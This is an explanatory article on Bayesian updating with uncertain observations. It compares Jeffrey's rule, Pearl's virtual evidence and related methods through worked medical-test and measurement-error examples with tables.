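# Updating a Bayesian prior on uncertain observations

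## Conditioning on a known value, and what an uncertain observation lacks

In Bayesian probability theory, a probability is a degree of belief, and learning means revising those degrees when evidence arrives. The standard way to revise them, called conditioning, starts from an observation whose exact value the reasoner knows, such as a positive test result or a thermometer reading of 21.4 degrees. Much evidence is less certain, such as a witness's belief that a car seen at dusk was probably blue, or a laboratory measurement with an error bar. In these cases, the reasoner has a probability distribution over the values the observation might have had.

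Work on the problem goes back at least to 1965, when the philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a method in *The Logic of Decision*. The computer scientist Judea Pearl proposed another in 1988, and Tolpin and colleagues a third in 2021. The three can give very different answers to the same question. Munk, Mead and Wood (2022), in *Uncertain Evidence in Probabilistic Models and Stochastic Simulators*, found that most researchers who had compared methods were reluctant to take a stand on when each is appropriate, which leaves practitioners with little guidance on how to use an observation that has an error bar.

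### The ordinary calculation

Let x be the hidden quantity, the thing the reasoner wants to learn about, such as whether a patient has a disease. Let y be the observable, such as the result of a test. The prior p(x) gives the probability of each value of x before the observation. The likelihood p(y|x) gives the probability of each result y if x has a particular value. Once the reasoner knows y, Bayes's rule gives the posterior, the new probability of x:

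p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x) / p(y)

The denominator is the prior predictive distribution, the probability that the model gives to y before any evidence. It averages the likelihood over the prior:

p(y) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(x)

For continuous quantities an integral replaces the sum. After the update the same kind of average, now over the posterior, gives a forecast for a further observation y′. This is the posterior predictive distribution:

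p(y′|y) = Σₓ p(y′|x) p(x|y)

The last formula assumes that the two observations are independent given x, so the first changes the probability of the second only by changing the distribution of x.

Conditioning on a proposition E sets the probability of E to 1 and preserves all probabilities conditional on E (Yablo 2026, *Fine-Grained Evidence*). In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey turns these effects into two requirements for conditioning to be right: the reasoner must now fully believe E, and E must be as relevant to every other proposition after the update as before. A doctor who learns that a test was positive, and in the same moment that the batch was faulty, meets the first requirement but not the second, because the old value of p(disease | positive) no longer applies.

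One more formula belongs to the basic equipment, because it measures how far one distribution lies from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]

D(q‖p) is zero when the distributions p and q are identical and positive otherwise. It usually differs from D(p‖q), so it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

### Two models

Model A is a medical test, with numbers from Jacobs (2024), in *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data*. The disease has a prevalence of 5%. The test has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it comes out positive for 90% of people with the disease, and a specificity of 60%, meaning that it comes out negative for 60% of people without it. The other 40% of healthy people get a false alarm. The prior predictive probability of a positive result is therefore

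p(positive) = 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.045 + 0.38 = 0.425

and conditioning on a clear result gives

p(disease | positive) = 0.045 / 0.425 ≈ 0.106

p(disease | negative) = 0.005 / 0.575 ≈ 0.009

Even a clear positive leaves the disease unlikely, because false positives (0.38 of all tests) far outnumber true positives (0.045). The last column of the table gives the posterior predictive probability that a second test on the same person is positive.

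| Result | Prior predictive probability | Disease probability afterwards | Probability that a second test is positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.425 | 0.106 | 0.453 |
| Negative | 0.575 | 0.009 | 0.404 |

The average of the two posteriors, weighted by the prior predictive probabilities of the results, is 0.05, which is the prevalence. Before seeing the result, a reasoner therefore has no reason to expect the probability of disease to rise or fall on average.

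Model B is continuous and comes from Munk and colleagues. Write N(m, s²) for a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The hidden quantity x has the prior N(1, 1), and an instrument measures it with a standard error of 0.3, so y given x is N(x, 0.3²). The prior predictive distribution of y is N(1, 1.09), because the two variances add. For an exact reading y, the posterior is also normal, with mean 1 + (y − 1)/1.09 and a standard deviation of 0.287 that does not depend on y. An exact reading of 2 moves the mean of x from 1 to 1.917, most of the way to the reading, because the instrument is much more precise than the prior. A second reading would then have the predictive distribution N(1.917, 0.415²).

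### Where the reported distribution fails to fit

Now suppose the test strip is blurred and the technician's note reads "positive, 0.8", or the instrument displays "2, plus or minus 1". The reasoner then has a reported distribution q(y) instead of a value of y. For the strip, q puts 0.8 on positive and 0.2 on negative; for the instrument, q is N(2, 1) by the usual convention. The KL divergence of q from the prior predictive distribution is about 0.29 nats for the strip and 0.46 nats for the instrument, so there is something to learn from both reports.

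Bayes's rule can't update on q, because it takes a single value of y and returns one posterior. It returns 0.106 for "positive" and 0.009 for "negative", but q is a set of weights on the possible values, and neither the prior nor the likelihood determines how to use those weights. Model B has a separate posterior for every real number that the reading might have been, and the prior and likelihood again don't determine how to combine them. Munk and colleagues conclude that standard Bayesian inference is incompatible with this kind of evidence.

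Two shortcuts discard the uncertainty. One is to round 0.8 up to "positive", which gives 0.106, the same answer as for a perfectly legible strip. Rounding a note that read "positive, 0.51" would also give 0.106. The other is to drop the "plus or minus 1" and condition on a reading of 2. The posterior for x then has a standard deviation of 0.287, as if the display had shown no error bar.

A better reply is to treat the report itself as the observation. The reasoner knows for certain that the technician wrote "positive, 0.8" and can condition on that. This is sound Bayesian practice, but it needs a likelihood for the note, meaning how often the technician would write exactly those words for patients with the disease and for patients without it. Model A contains the frequency of positive strips but nothing about technicians. The reasoner cannot work out the missing frequencies from the figure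 0.8 without first deciding what the figure means. Munk and colleagues grant that it is ideal to remodel the system to account for the uncertainty, but add that this is rarely easy.

### Evidence without a sentence

Sometimes the reasoner lacks more than a likelihood, because they cannot state what they observed. In Jeffrey's standard example, someone looks at a piece of cloth by candlelight, and it seems green but might be blue. The person reasonably changes their probabilities for the colours, but it is hard to name the proposition they have learned. "The cloth is green" is too strong, since they do not fully believe it. "The cloth looks greenish" is certain enough, but it omits most of what changed their probabilities, which was the particular look of that cloth in that light.

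In *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (1983), the statisticians Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell describe a listener who is about to hear a recording of Shakespeare on the radio. The listener knows that the reader is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud and gives each a probability of one half. On hearing the voice, the listener becomes fairly confident, though not certain, that it is Olivier. In Jeffrey's retelling, the listener favours Gielgud, whose probability rises from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Definite features of the sound cause and justify the shift, but the listener cannot describe them in a sentence that he or she fully believes. Such a sentence would be immensely long, and the listener would not recognise it if somebody else produced it.

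Jeffrey argues that a listener can have good reason to be pretty sure without being able to put the evidence into a sentence. The obvious objection is that there surely was definite evidence, so some sentence must express it, and conditioning on that sentence would yield the right posterior. Jeffrey does not dispute that such a sentence would be good to have, but he replies that few people could supply one and that this inability is not a sign of irrationality. We also recognise friends' faces and handwriting without being able to state the evidence. The senses, he writes, "are not telegraph lines" that deliver sentences ready to condition on. In the chapter *Decision*, he describes how he and his wife came upon a small crowd on Broadway, with police and cameramen, and gradually became sure that the man shaking their hands was Mayor Dinkins. At no point could they have listed the sensory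 data that raised their probability towards 1.

This answer is convincing for human perception, but less so for instruments, whose raw output people can store and inspect. A digital recording of the voice is definite, and a computer can represent the proposition that the recording consists of these samples. But conditioning on that proposition would require the probability of that exact sequence of samples given each of the two readers, and no listener had such probabilities before the broadcast.

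Diaconis and Zabell treat these as separate obstacles. The problem of probable knowledge arises when someone learns that the odds on an event have changed, rather than that the event occurred. For example, a detective learns that the murderer was probably a woman. The problem of unanticipated knowledge arises when something definite occurred but the reasoner had never assigned it a probability. Their example is a doctor who has assigned probabilities to the eight possible outcomes of three trials of a new operation, each a success or a failure. A colleague then mentions that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times with 80 successes. The doctor may fully believe this, but cannot apply Bayes's rule directly because the report does not correspond to any event among the eight outcomes.

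A few new probabilities do not always capture everything the observation conveyed. Diaconis and Zabell point out that the sound quality of the Shakespeare recording might also carry information about its date. *The input problem for Jeffrey conditioning* raises a similar objection to the usual cloth example, arguing that hypotheses about colour alone are too coarse to represent what someone learns from a glimpse in dim light. Someone who sees the cloth by candlelight presumably learns something about the light as well.

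### What a reported distribution can mean

When the evidence cannot be stated in a sentence, we have to update on the reported distribution instead, so it matters what that distribution means. Chan and Darwiche (2003), in *On the Revision of Probabilistic Beliefs Using Uncertain Evidence*, treat the interpretation of informal evidential statements as a separate question. The meaning is largely unclear from ordinary language. Jacobs (2018), in *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind*, considers a person who saw an object in the dark and is only 70% sure that it is red. The 70% may be the strength of the evidence for red, or it may describe a state of affairs in which red has probability 0.7.

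Laboratory measurements can be just as ambiguous. Munk and colleagues give the example of a student who times a falling ball and records 0.5 seconds, plus or minus 0.05. This could mean that the true time has a normal distribution around 0.5, or that the stopwatch showed exactly 0.5 and the error describes how its readings scatter around the true time. The first interpretation gives a distribution for the true time given the reading, while the second gives a distribution for the reading given the true time, and they require different calculations.

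The note "positive, 0.8" can mean three things. One is the reasoner's new opinion about y, all things considered. For example, a doctor who has studied the blurred strip and knows how often such tests come out positive might end up 80% sure that this one did. Jeffrey's rule is the method for a distribution of this kind.

The report may instead give the strength of a noisy signal about y, separately from the reasoner's prior beliefs. For example, an optical scanner might return a signal that is four times as probable from a positive strip as from a negative one. The numbers 0.8 and 0.2 express this strength, as would 0.4 and 0.1, because only their ratio matters. Pearl's method of virtual evidence uses this interpretation.

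The distribution may instead record observed frequencies of y. For example, a laboratory runs the test many times on one patient, and 80% of the strips come out clearly positive. The distribution then summarises many exact observations, all made while x kept the same value. Stochastic conditioning, the method of Tolpin and colleagues, takes the whole distribution as the datum. Such a distribution can also conflict with the model. In model A, the long-run share of positives should be 90% for a patient with the disease and 40% for one without it, so 80% matches neither. In model B, repeated readings of one fixed quantity should have a standard deviation of 0.3, so a standard deviation of 1 would be more than three times too large for any value of x.

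## Reading the distribution as a new opinion: Jeffrey's rule

If "positive, 0.8" is a doctor's new opinion about the blurred test strip, all things considered, Jeffrey's rule uses it to update the doctor's opinion about the patient. The rule assumes that looking at the strip didn't change what the doctor would conclude about the patient from a clear positive or a clear negative.

### The rule and the condition behind it

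Take a list of possible values of y, exactly one of which is the true one. Probability theorists call such a list a partition, and "positive" and "negative" make up the smallest useful example. The reasoner starts with the prior model p and comes out of some experience with new probabilities q(y) for the values on the list. Jeffrey's rule sets the new probability of x at

p′(x) = Σ p(x|y) q(y)

where the sum runs over the values of y. In words, work out the posterior that ordinary conditioning would give for each value of y, then average these posteriors with the new probabilities as weights. For a continuous observable the sum becomes an integral:

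p′(x) = ∫ p(x|y) q(y) dy

The derivation takes two lines:

p′(x) = Σ p′(x|y) q(y)  (law of total probability)

p′(x|y) = p(x|y)  (rigidity)

The first line holds for any coherent new probabilities that give the values of y the weights q(y). The second line is an assumption, called rigidity, that the evidence changes the probabilities of y but not the probabilities of anything else given y. Substituting the second line into the first gives the rule.

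Jeffrey points out that rigidity is necessary for the rule as well as sufficient. If the rule gives the right new probability for every proposition, then the new probability of "disease and positive" is p(disease | positive) q(positive). Dividing by q(positive) gives the new probability of disease given a positive result, which equals the old one, as rigidity requires. Jeffrey concludes that there is no general question of whether the rule or conditioning is right, because each is correct where its own conditions hold and unjustifiable elsewhere.

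He illustrates the condition with the Shakespeare recording. Let H be the hypothesis that the reader, whoever he is, loved the actress Vivien Leigh. Before the broadcast the listener thinks H very likely if the reader is Olivier, who married her, and very unlikely if he is Gielgud. Say that these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05. With the two readers equally likely, H has probability 0.5. The voice then makes the listener 90% sure of Gielgud, and the rule gives

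p′(H) = 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.14

The sound is not evidence about either man's affections, so the 0.95 and the 0.05 stay the same. The listener's opinion of H changes only because the odds on the two readers have changed.

If q puts all its weight on one value of y, only one term of the sum remains, so p′(x) is the ordinary posterior p(x|y). Conditioning is therefore the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which the reasoner becomes certain of y. Like conditioning, the rule can't handle a report that gives weight to a value of y with prior probability zero, because p(x|y) is undefined for that value.

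### A Victorian horse race

Jeffrey introduced the rule in 1957, eight years before *The Logic of Decision*, and called the subject probability kinematics. In *Updating Subjective Probability*, Diaconis and Zabell (1982) noted that the Oxford astronomer Donkin had partly anticipated the rule in 1851, and they found related passages in Boole and Keynes. Griffeath and Snell independently proposed the rule in 1974.

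The clearest early case is a textbook exercise in Whitworth's *Choice and Chance*, already present in the 1870 edition. Three horses A, B and C have chances of 2/11, 4/11 and 5/11 of winning a race. Some news in favour of A then raises its chance to 1/2, and the problem is to find the new chances of the other two. Whitworth reasons that A loses if either B or C wins, and that the chance of A losing has dropped from 9/11 to 1/2, a reduction in the ratio 18 to 11. The chances of B and C winning shrink in the same ratio, to 4/18 and 5/18.

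This is Jeffrey's rule applied to the partition "A wins" and "A loses". The news changes the weights to 1/2 each. Given that A loses, B's chance is 4/9 and C's is 5/9, both before and after the news.

Whitworth derives the answer from a general principle, his Rule IX: when new knowledge changes the probability of an event, the probability of each way it can happen changes by the same factor. He starts with an event that can happen in seven ways, each with probability 1/10, so the event has probability 7/10. New information then raises this to 9/10. He writes that there are still only seven ways and they are still equally likely, so each now has probability 9/70. He extends this to ways with unequal probabilities by splitting them into smaller, equally likely ones.

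The word "still" expresses the rigidity assumption. Whitworth takes for granted that the news leaves the seven ways equally likely and, in the race, that it concerns A alone. If the news were that C had gone lame, A's chance might also rise to 1/2, but a chance of 5/18 for C would be absurd. The exercise mentions only "circumstances" in A's favour, so the reader has to supply the assumption.

Whitworth then derives ordinary conditioning from the same principle. A bag holds five balls, either all white or all black, with equal probability. Someone adds a white ball, then draws a ball at random, which is white. Before the draw, the probability that the bag was all white and the draw would be white was 1/2, and the probability that the five balls were black and the added white ball would be drawn was 1/12. The total probability of a white draw was therefore 7/12. Seeing the white ball raises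 this to 1, which multiplies it by 12/7, and the same factor turns 1/2 into 6/7 and 1/12 into 1/7. Whitworth started with the general rule and treated certainty as one of its cases, whereas modern textbooks present conditioning as the basic operation and Jeffrey's rule as an extension of it.

In the notation used here, his principle is

p′(x, y) = p(x, y) × q(y) / p(y)

The update multiplies the probability of every combination that includes a given value of y by the same factor, the new probability of that value divided by the old one. Summing over y gives Jeffrey's rule again.

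### The two models

For the medical test with q(positive) = 0.8, the averaging form gives

p′(disease) = 0.8 × 0.1059 + 0.2 × 0.0087 = 0.0864

The ratio form gives the same answer with more detail. The factor is 0.8/0.425 for positive results and 0.2/0.575 for negative results.

| Combination | Before | Factor | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, positive | 0.045 | 1.882 | 0.0847 |
| No disease, positive | 0.380 | 1.882 | 0.7153 |
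| Disease, negative | 0.005 | 0.348 | 0.0017 |
| No disease, negative | 0.570 | 0.348 | 0.1983 |

The two disease rows add up to 0.0864, which is higher than the prevalence of 0.05 and lower than the 0.106 that follows from a clear positive. This probability is a weighted average of the results for a clear positive and a clear negative, so no opinion about the strip could move it above 0.106 or below 0.009. In this model it is linear in q, starting at 0.0087 and rising by slightly less than 0.001 for each percentage point of confidence that the strip is positive.

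In the continuous model, an exact reading y gives x a mean of 1 + (y − 1)/1.09 and a variance of 0.0826. With q = N(2, 1), the average of the posterior means is 1 + 1/1.09 = 1.917. The new variance of x is the 0.0826 that would remain even after an exact reading, plus the variance of the posterior means, which comes from not knowing the reading and equals (1/1.09)² × 1 = 0.8417. The new distribution of x is therefore normal with mean 1.917 and variance 0.924.

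The general formula has the same form. Let the prior on x be N(μ, τ²), let the instrument have error variance σ², and let the report be q = N(m, s²). Write k = τ²/(τ² + σ²) for the gain, the fraction of the distance to an exact reading that the mean of x moves. Then

new mean = μ + k(m − μ)

new variance = kσ² + k²s²

The first term of the variance, kσ², is the ordinary posterior variance. The second is the squared gain times the report's variance. As s shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes and the update reduces to ordinary conditioning on the reading m.

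### What counts as a neutral report

Suppose the doctor cannot read the strip and so keeps the model's original probability of a positive result, 0.425. Jeffrey's rule then gives the prevalence, 0.05, because the two posteriors, weighted by 0.425 and 0.575, average to the prior. In every model, a report q(y) equal to the prior predictive distribution p(y) leaves the prior unchanged.

A doctor who can't read the strip might instead write "50:50", meaning "no idea". The rule then gives 0.5 × 0.1059 + 0.5 × 0.0087 = 0.057, so the probability of disease rises even though the doctor has learned nothing. The arithmetic is correct, because raising the probability of a positive result from 42.5% to 50% also raises the probability of disease. The doctor's mistake was to write 50% instead of leaving the probability at 42.5%.

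The error here is small only because 0.425 is close to one half. With a disease prevalence of 0.1% and a test with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, about 1.1% of strips come out positive, and a clear positive raises the probability of disease to only 8.3%. If the doctor writes "50:50" for an illegible strip, Jeffrey's rule puts the probability of disease at 4.1%, which is 41 times the prevalence. To leave it at 0.1%, the doctor would have to report a 0.011 probability that the strip is positive.

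In the continuous model the corresponding question is about width. The report N(2, s²) gives these results for different values of s, starting from a prior on x with mean 1 and standard deviation 1:

| Standard deviation of the report | New mean of x | New standard deviation of x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact reading) | 1.917 | 0.287 |
| 0.3 | 1.917 | 0.398 |
| 1 | 1.917 | 0.961 |
| 1.044 | 1.917 | 1.000 |
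| 2 | 1.917 | 1.857 |

The mean of x is the same in every row. A report with an error bar of 2 moves the mean just as far as an exact reading, although people who treat "plus or minus" as a sign of a poor instrument expect a vaguer report to have less influence. The width of the report affects only the width of the updated distribution for x. In the last row, the reasoner is much less sure about x than before the report came in.

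The posterior is wider than the prior exactly when the report is wider than the prior predictive distribution of y, which has a standard deviation of 1.044 in this model. The ordinary posterior variance kσ² equals (1 − k)τ², so the new variance exceeds the prior variance τ² exactly when k²s² > kτ², or s² > τ² + σ². That sum is the prior predictive variance, 1.09.

Such a report can be correct. If a trustworthy colleague glances at the display and says only that the number was surprising, the reasoner should move probability from the middle of the distribution of y to its tails, and should become less sure of x. But blur in the display is not by itself a reason to do this. If someone expects y to be around 1, give or take 1.04, and then gets a poor look at a display that seems to show 2, they should combine the look with their earlier expectation. The resulting opinion about y should be narrower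 than the expectation and centred somewhere between 1 and 2.

In all these cases, the distribution q must be the reasoner's whole opinion about y, with the prior opinion already taken into account, because the rule replaces the old probabilities of y with q. A figure from a technician who has never seen the patient's file, or from an instrument whose error bar describes only its own noise, leaves out that prior opinion. Using such a figure as q discards the model's prior information about how likely each result was.

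### A hundred operations at another hospital

The requirement is easier to see when nobody supplies a distribution. For example, a doctor has probabilities for the eight possible outcomes of three operations, then hears that 80 out of 100 operations elsewhere succeeded. Diaconis and Zabell compare four ways of responding.

The doctor could reassess all eight probabilities from scratch, or could pretend not to have heard the news, judge the joint probability it would have had with each outcome, and then condition on the news. Diaconis and Zabell call the second method retrospective conditioning and, citing psychological research on hindsight, regard it as extremely hard to do honestly. They also doubt that it saves any work, because judging the joint probability of an outcome and the news is as difficult as judging the outcome's new probability directly.

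A third response is to treat the three future operations as exchangeable with the 100 past ones, meaning that reordering any sequence of successes and failures would not change the probability the doctor gives it. Standard Bayesian calculations then apply. But the doctor might well reject that assumption, because the two hospitals and their patients may differ.

Jeffrey's rule needs a weaker assumption. Suppose the doctor considered the three future operations exchangeable, so that success-success-failure had the same probability as failure-success-success. The colleague's figures contain no information about the order of the next three results, so the doctor's new probabilities should have the same symmetry. If we group the eight outcomes by number of successes, from zero to three, the probability of each outcome given its group is the same before and after the news, which is the rigidity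 condition. For example, given exactly two successes, each of the three possible orders has probability 1/3. Rigidity follows here from exchangeability, a judgement the doctor can examine. It would fail if the colleague added that most of the 20 failures came early, while the surgeons were still learning.

The doctor now has to supply only the new probabilities of the four totals. Say that these are 0.02, 0.12, 0.36 and 0.50 for zero, one, two and three successes. The rule spreads the 0.36 evenly, giving 0.12 to each sequence with exactly one failure. It also gives the first operation a probability of success of

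0.12 × 1/3 + 0.36 × 2/3 + 0.50 = 0.78

The doctor chooses the four numbers. The report of 80 successes in 100 is evidence about them but doesn't determine them, and a doctor who thought the other hospital had easier patients would choose lower figures. Diaconis and Zabell count the reduction from eight judgements to four as the rule's practical advantage. The rule gives no method for making those four judgements well.

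### Which changes of opinion fit the rule

In the surgery case, the doctor started with a natural partition and used it to build the new probabilities. We can also start with somebody's probabilities before and after a change of opinion, and ask whether there is a partition on which Jeffrey's rule leads from the first set to the second.

Diaconis and Zabell prove that ordinary conditioning can turn the distribution P into P* exactly when there is a fixed number B such that P* never gives any outcome more than B times its old probability. They allow the event conditioned on to lie outside the original list of outcomes, so any unstated piece of evidence could count. With finitely many outcomes, the bound is easy to satisfy. The largest factor in the table for the medical test is 1.882, so the doctor's change of opinion could have come from conditioning on some further event. With infinitely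 many outcomes, the bound can fail. Conditioning can always turn a geometric distribution into a Poisson one, but it can't do the reverse, because the Poisson probabilities of large numbers shrink so much faster that the ratio of geometric to Poisson probabilities grows without limit.

Jeffrey's rule has no such restriction. It can lead from any distribution on a countable set to any other that gives positive probability to the same outcomes. The partition that achieves this puts outcomes in the same cell when they have the same ratio of new probability to old. Every probability within a cell then changes by the same factor, so the probabilities given the cell stay the same, as rigidity requires. This is also the coarsest partition that works, because rigidity forces all outcomes in a cell to have the same ratio. A coarser partition requires fewer new probabilities from the reasoner.

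Diaconis and Zabell recognised this as a familiar result from statistics. A summary of some data is sufficient for a family of distributions if, given the summary, every distribution in the family assigns the same probabilities to the remaining details. A statistician who has a sufficient summary can discard the rest of the data without losing information about which distribution is right. If the family consists of just the old opinion and the new one, a partition is sufficient exactly when rigidity holds on it, and statisticians call the coarsest such partition minimal sufficient.

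In the medical test, the four combinations have only two ratios, 1.882 and 0.348, so the coarsest partition is "positive" and "negative", as we would expect. An observer who knew only the doctor's probabilities before and after could work out that the change had come through the test result.

The theorem is a weaker argument for the rule than it may appear, because it covers every change of opinion with the same support, including foolish ones. It takes the new distribution as given and describes how that distribution relates to the old one. Someone still trying to find the new distribution can't compute the ratios, and so can't use them to choose a partition.

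The partition may also be useless even when rigidity holds. Jeffrey notes that with finitely many outcomes, rigidity always holds for the finest partition, in which every outcome with positive probability has its own cell. This is because, given a single fully specified outcome, every proposition has probability 0 or 1 regardless of the evidence. But to apply the rule there, the reasoner must supply a new probability for every outcome, which in his words is "to start over from scratch". The change from a Poisson to a geometric distribution comes close to this, since even the coarsest partition for which rigidity holds has no more than two numbers in any cell.

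The same thing can happen in the medical test. Suppose the doctor learns that the strip came from a faulty batch, in which 70% of strips turn positive whether or not the patient is ill. The doctor is now 70% sure of a positive result but should leave the probability of disease at 0.05, because the test is uninformative. The new probabilities of the four combinations, in the order of the table, are 0.035, 0.665, 0.015 and 0.285. Their ratios to the old ones are 0.78, 1.75, 3 and 0.5. All four ratios differ, so the coarsest partition that satisfies rigidity is the full list of combinations, and the rule only returns the probabilities the doctor put in. If the doctor applied the rule to "positive" and "negative" with q(positive) = 0.7, the probability of disease would come out as 0.077 instead of 0.05.

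## Reading the distribution as noisy evidence: virtual evidence

An optical scanner may give a signal that is four times as probable from a positive strip as from a negative one. This ratio doesn't depend on how common positive strips are, so it can't serve as the doctor's updated probability that the strip is positive, which Jeffrey's rule requires. Pearl's method of virtual evidence uses the ratio directly and combines it with the prior by Bayes's rule.

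### Conditioning on an unstated event

Even when nobody can say exactly what the evidence was, something happened: the scanner produced a signal, or someone caught a glimpse of a piece of cloth. Pearl's method calls this event e and adds it to the model without describing it. The reasoner only has to judge how probable e is under each value of y. Write λ(y) for that probability, p(e|y). The method assumes that e depends on nothing in the model except y:

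p(e|x, y) = λ(y)

For the strip, this means that the scanner responds to a positive strip in the same way whether it came from an ill patient or a healthy one. Bayes's rule then gives

p(x|e) = p(x) Σ p(y|x) λ(y) / Σ p(y) λ(y)

where both sums run over the values of y. The sum in the numerator is the likelihood of e given x. For a continuous observable, integrals replace the sums:

p(x|e) = p(x) ∫ p(y|x) λ(y) dy / ∫ p(y) λ(y) dy

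Multiplying every λ(y) by the same constant doesn't change the posterior, because the constant cancels. The reasoner therefore needs only the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one value of y than under another. The λ values are not probabilities of y and don't have to add up to 1.

If e is possible under only one value of y, each sum has a single nonzero term. The λ in these two terms cancels, leaving p(x) p(y|x) / p(y), which is the ordinary posterior. If the observable is continuous, then as λ narrows to a spike at a single value, the formula approaches the same result. Ordinary conditioning is therefore a special case of virtual evidence, as it is of Jeffrey's rule.

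*Bayesian Network Reasoning with Uncertain Evidences* (Peng, Zhang and Pan, 2010) describes how the method works in a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows run between variables and each variable has a table of probabilities given the variables that point to it. The user adds a virtual node with a single incoming arrow, from y, and fills its table with numbers in the required likelihood ratio. The user then sets the node to its observed state, and the software conditions on it like any other observation. Many programs accept the ratio directly, so the user doesn't have to add the node.

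### The blurred strip

In model A, the scanner's ratio of 4:1 can be written as λ(positive) = 0.8 and λ(negative) = 0.2. The likelihood of the signal is then

for a patient with the disease: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

for a patient without it: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.44

and the probability of disease becomes

p(disease | e) = 0.05 × 0.74 / (0.05 × 0.74 + 0.95 × 0.44) = 0.037 / 0.455 = 0.0813

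A simulation of 1,000 patients gives the same numbers. It assigns each patient a disease status and a positive or negative strip in the proportions of model A, then keeps 80% of the patients with positive strips and 20% of those with negative strips.

| Combination | Simulated | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Disease, positive | 45 | 36 |
| No disease, positive | 380 | 304 |
| Disease, negative | 5 | 1 |
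| No disease, negative | 570 | 114 |
| Total | 1,000 | 455 |

Of the 455 patients who remain, 37 have the disease, so the probability of disease is again 0.0813. Of the same 455, 340 had positive strips, so the probability that the strip was positive is 340/455, or 0.747. This is below 0.8 because positive strips were slightly less common than negative ones before the signal was taken into account.

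A simulation of Jeffrey's rule would instead generate patients until 80% of those it kept had positive strips, however rare positive strips were. *Pearl’s and Jeffrey’s Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (Jacobs and Stein, 2023) also uses sampling programs to distinguish the two rules.

### Measurement error

Statisticians often do this without calling it virtual evidence. In a standard measurement-error model, an instrument gives a reading r equal to the true value of y plus random noise. If the noise is normal with standard deviation s, the likelihood λ(y) is the density at r of a normal distribution centred on y with that standard deviation. The reading is the event e, and the condition that e depends only on y becomes the usual assumption that the noise is independent of x.

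Munk and colleagues use virtual evidence for the student's stopwatch reading if the error describes how readings scatter around the true time. They use Jeffrey's rule if the error describes a distribution for the true time itself.

In model B, the display shows 2 and the error has a standard deviation of 1. This error comes on top of the 0.3 that already separates y from x, so given x, the displayed number has a variance of 0.09 + 1 = 1.09. With the notation of the previous section, where the prior on x is N(μ, τ²) and y has error variance σ² around x, the update is

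new mean = μ + K(r − μ)

new variance = (1 − K)τ²

K = τ² / (τ² + σ² + s²)

Here K is 1/2.09, so x has a new mean of 1.478 and a new variance of 0.522. Jeffrey's rule gave a mean of 1.917 and a variance of 0.924 for the same "2, plus or minus 1". The gain K now includes s, which makes the report count for less as its error bar widens:

| Standard deviation of the error | Mean of x | Standard deviation of x | Standard deviation of x under Jeffrey's rule |
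|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact reading) | 1.917 | 0.287 | 0.287 |
| 0.3 | 1.847 | 0.391 | 0.398 |
| 1 | 1.478 | 0.722 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 1.196 | 0.896 | 1.857 |
| 10 | 1.010 | 0.995 | 9.179 |

Under Jeffrey's rule the mean would be 1.917 in every row. With virtual evidence, a very poor instrument barely changes the reasoner's prior, which has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.

When the error is normal, it is easy to confuse λ with a distribution over y, because a bell curve centred on y and evaluated at r has the same value as one centred on r and evaluated at y. This symmetry fails if the size of the error depends on the true value. If an instrument's error is 10% of the quantity measured, for example, readings of a large y are more spread out than readings of a small one, so the likelihood of a reading of 2 is a lopsided function of y.

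### When a report carries no information

A scanner signal that positive and negative strips are equally likely to produce has a ratio of 1:1, so the λ values cancel from the formula and the prior is unchanged. A technician who writes "50:50" for an illegible strip therefore does no harm if the doctor reads the note as virtual evidence. In the earlier example of a disease with 0.1% prevalence, the probability of disease stays at 0.1%, whereas reading the note as a final opinion about the strip raised it to 4.1%.

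It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and treat a final opinion as virtual evidence. For the same rare disease, if the technician can't read the strip, they might write 0.011, the usual share of positives. This is correct as a final opinion, and Jeffrey's rule leaves the probability of disease at 0.1%. Treated as virtual evidence, the same number favors a negative strip by about 90 to 1, and the probability of disease falls to about 0.011%. Jacobs says that we learn nothing from Pearl's rule when the likelihood is uniform, and nothing from Jeffrey's rule when the report matches what we already predicted. He describes Pearl's rule as improving an existing opinion and Jeffrey's as correcting it.

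### Converting one rule into the other

The two rules are mathematically closer than these examples suggest. Because e depends only on y, learning e can't change the probability of x once y is fixed. Virtual evidence therefore always satisfies the rigidity condition, p(x|y, e) = p(x|y), and gives the same final probabilities as Jeffrey's rule applied with the new probabilities of y.

Chan and Darwiche used this connection to convert each kind of report into the other. To go from virtual evidence to Jeffrey's rule, work out what the evidence does to y:

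q(y) = λ(y) p(y) / Σ λ(y) p(y)

To go from Jeffrey's rule to virtual evidence, divide the new probabilities of y by the old ones:

λ(y) ∝ q(y) / p(y)

In model A, virtual evidence at 4:1 makes a positive strip 0.747 probable. Jeffrey's rule with that figure gives 0.747 × 0.1059 + 0.253 × 0.0087 = 0.0813, as before. In the other direction, a doctor whose final opinion is 0.8 has the ratio

(0.8 / 0.425) : (0.2 / 0.575) = 1.882 : 0.348 = 5.41 : 1

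Virtual evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5.41:1 gives a disease probability of 0.0864, the same as Jeffrey's rule gave for 0.8. The ratio is 1.882 divided by 0.348, the two factors from the earlier table for Jeffrey's rule.

In model B, virtual evidence from a display showing 2 with an error of 1 leaves y with the distribution N(1.522, 0.522), and Jeffrey's rule with that distribution reproduces the mean of 1.478 for x. But to reproduce Jeffrey's rule with N(2, 1), the display would have to show 13.1 with an error of 3.5. The prior predictive distribution of y is N(1, 1.09), so good evidence for a value near 2 would narrow it. Only a very imprecise reading of a very distant value could move its centre a full unit while leaving it nearly as wide. If "2, plus or minus 1" came from an instrument, this mismatch is a strong hint that Jeffrey's rule was the wrong way to use it.

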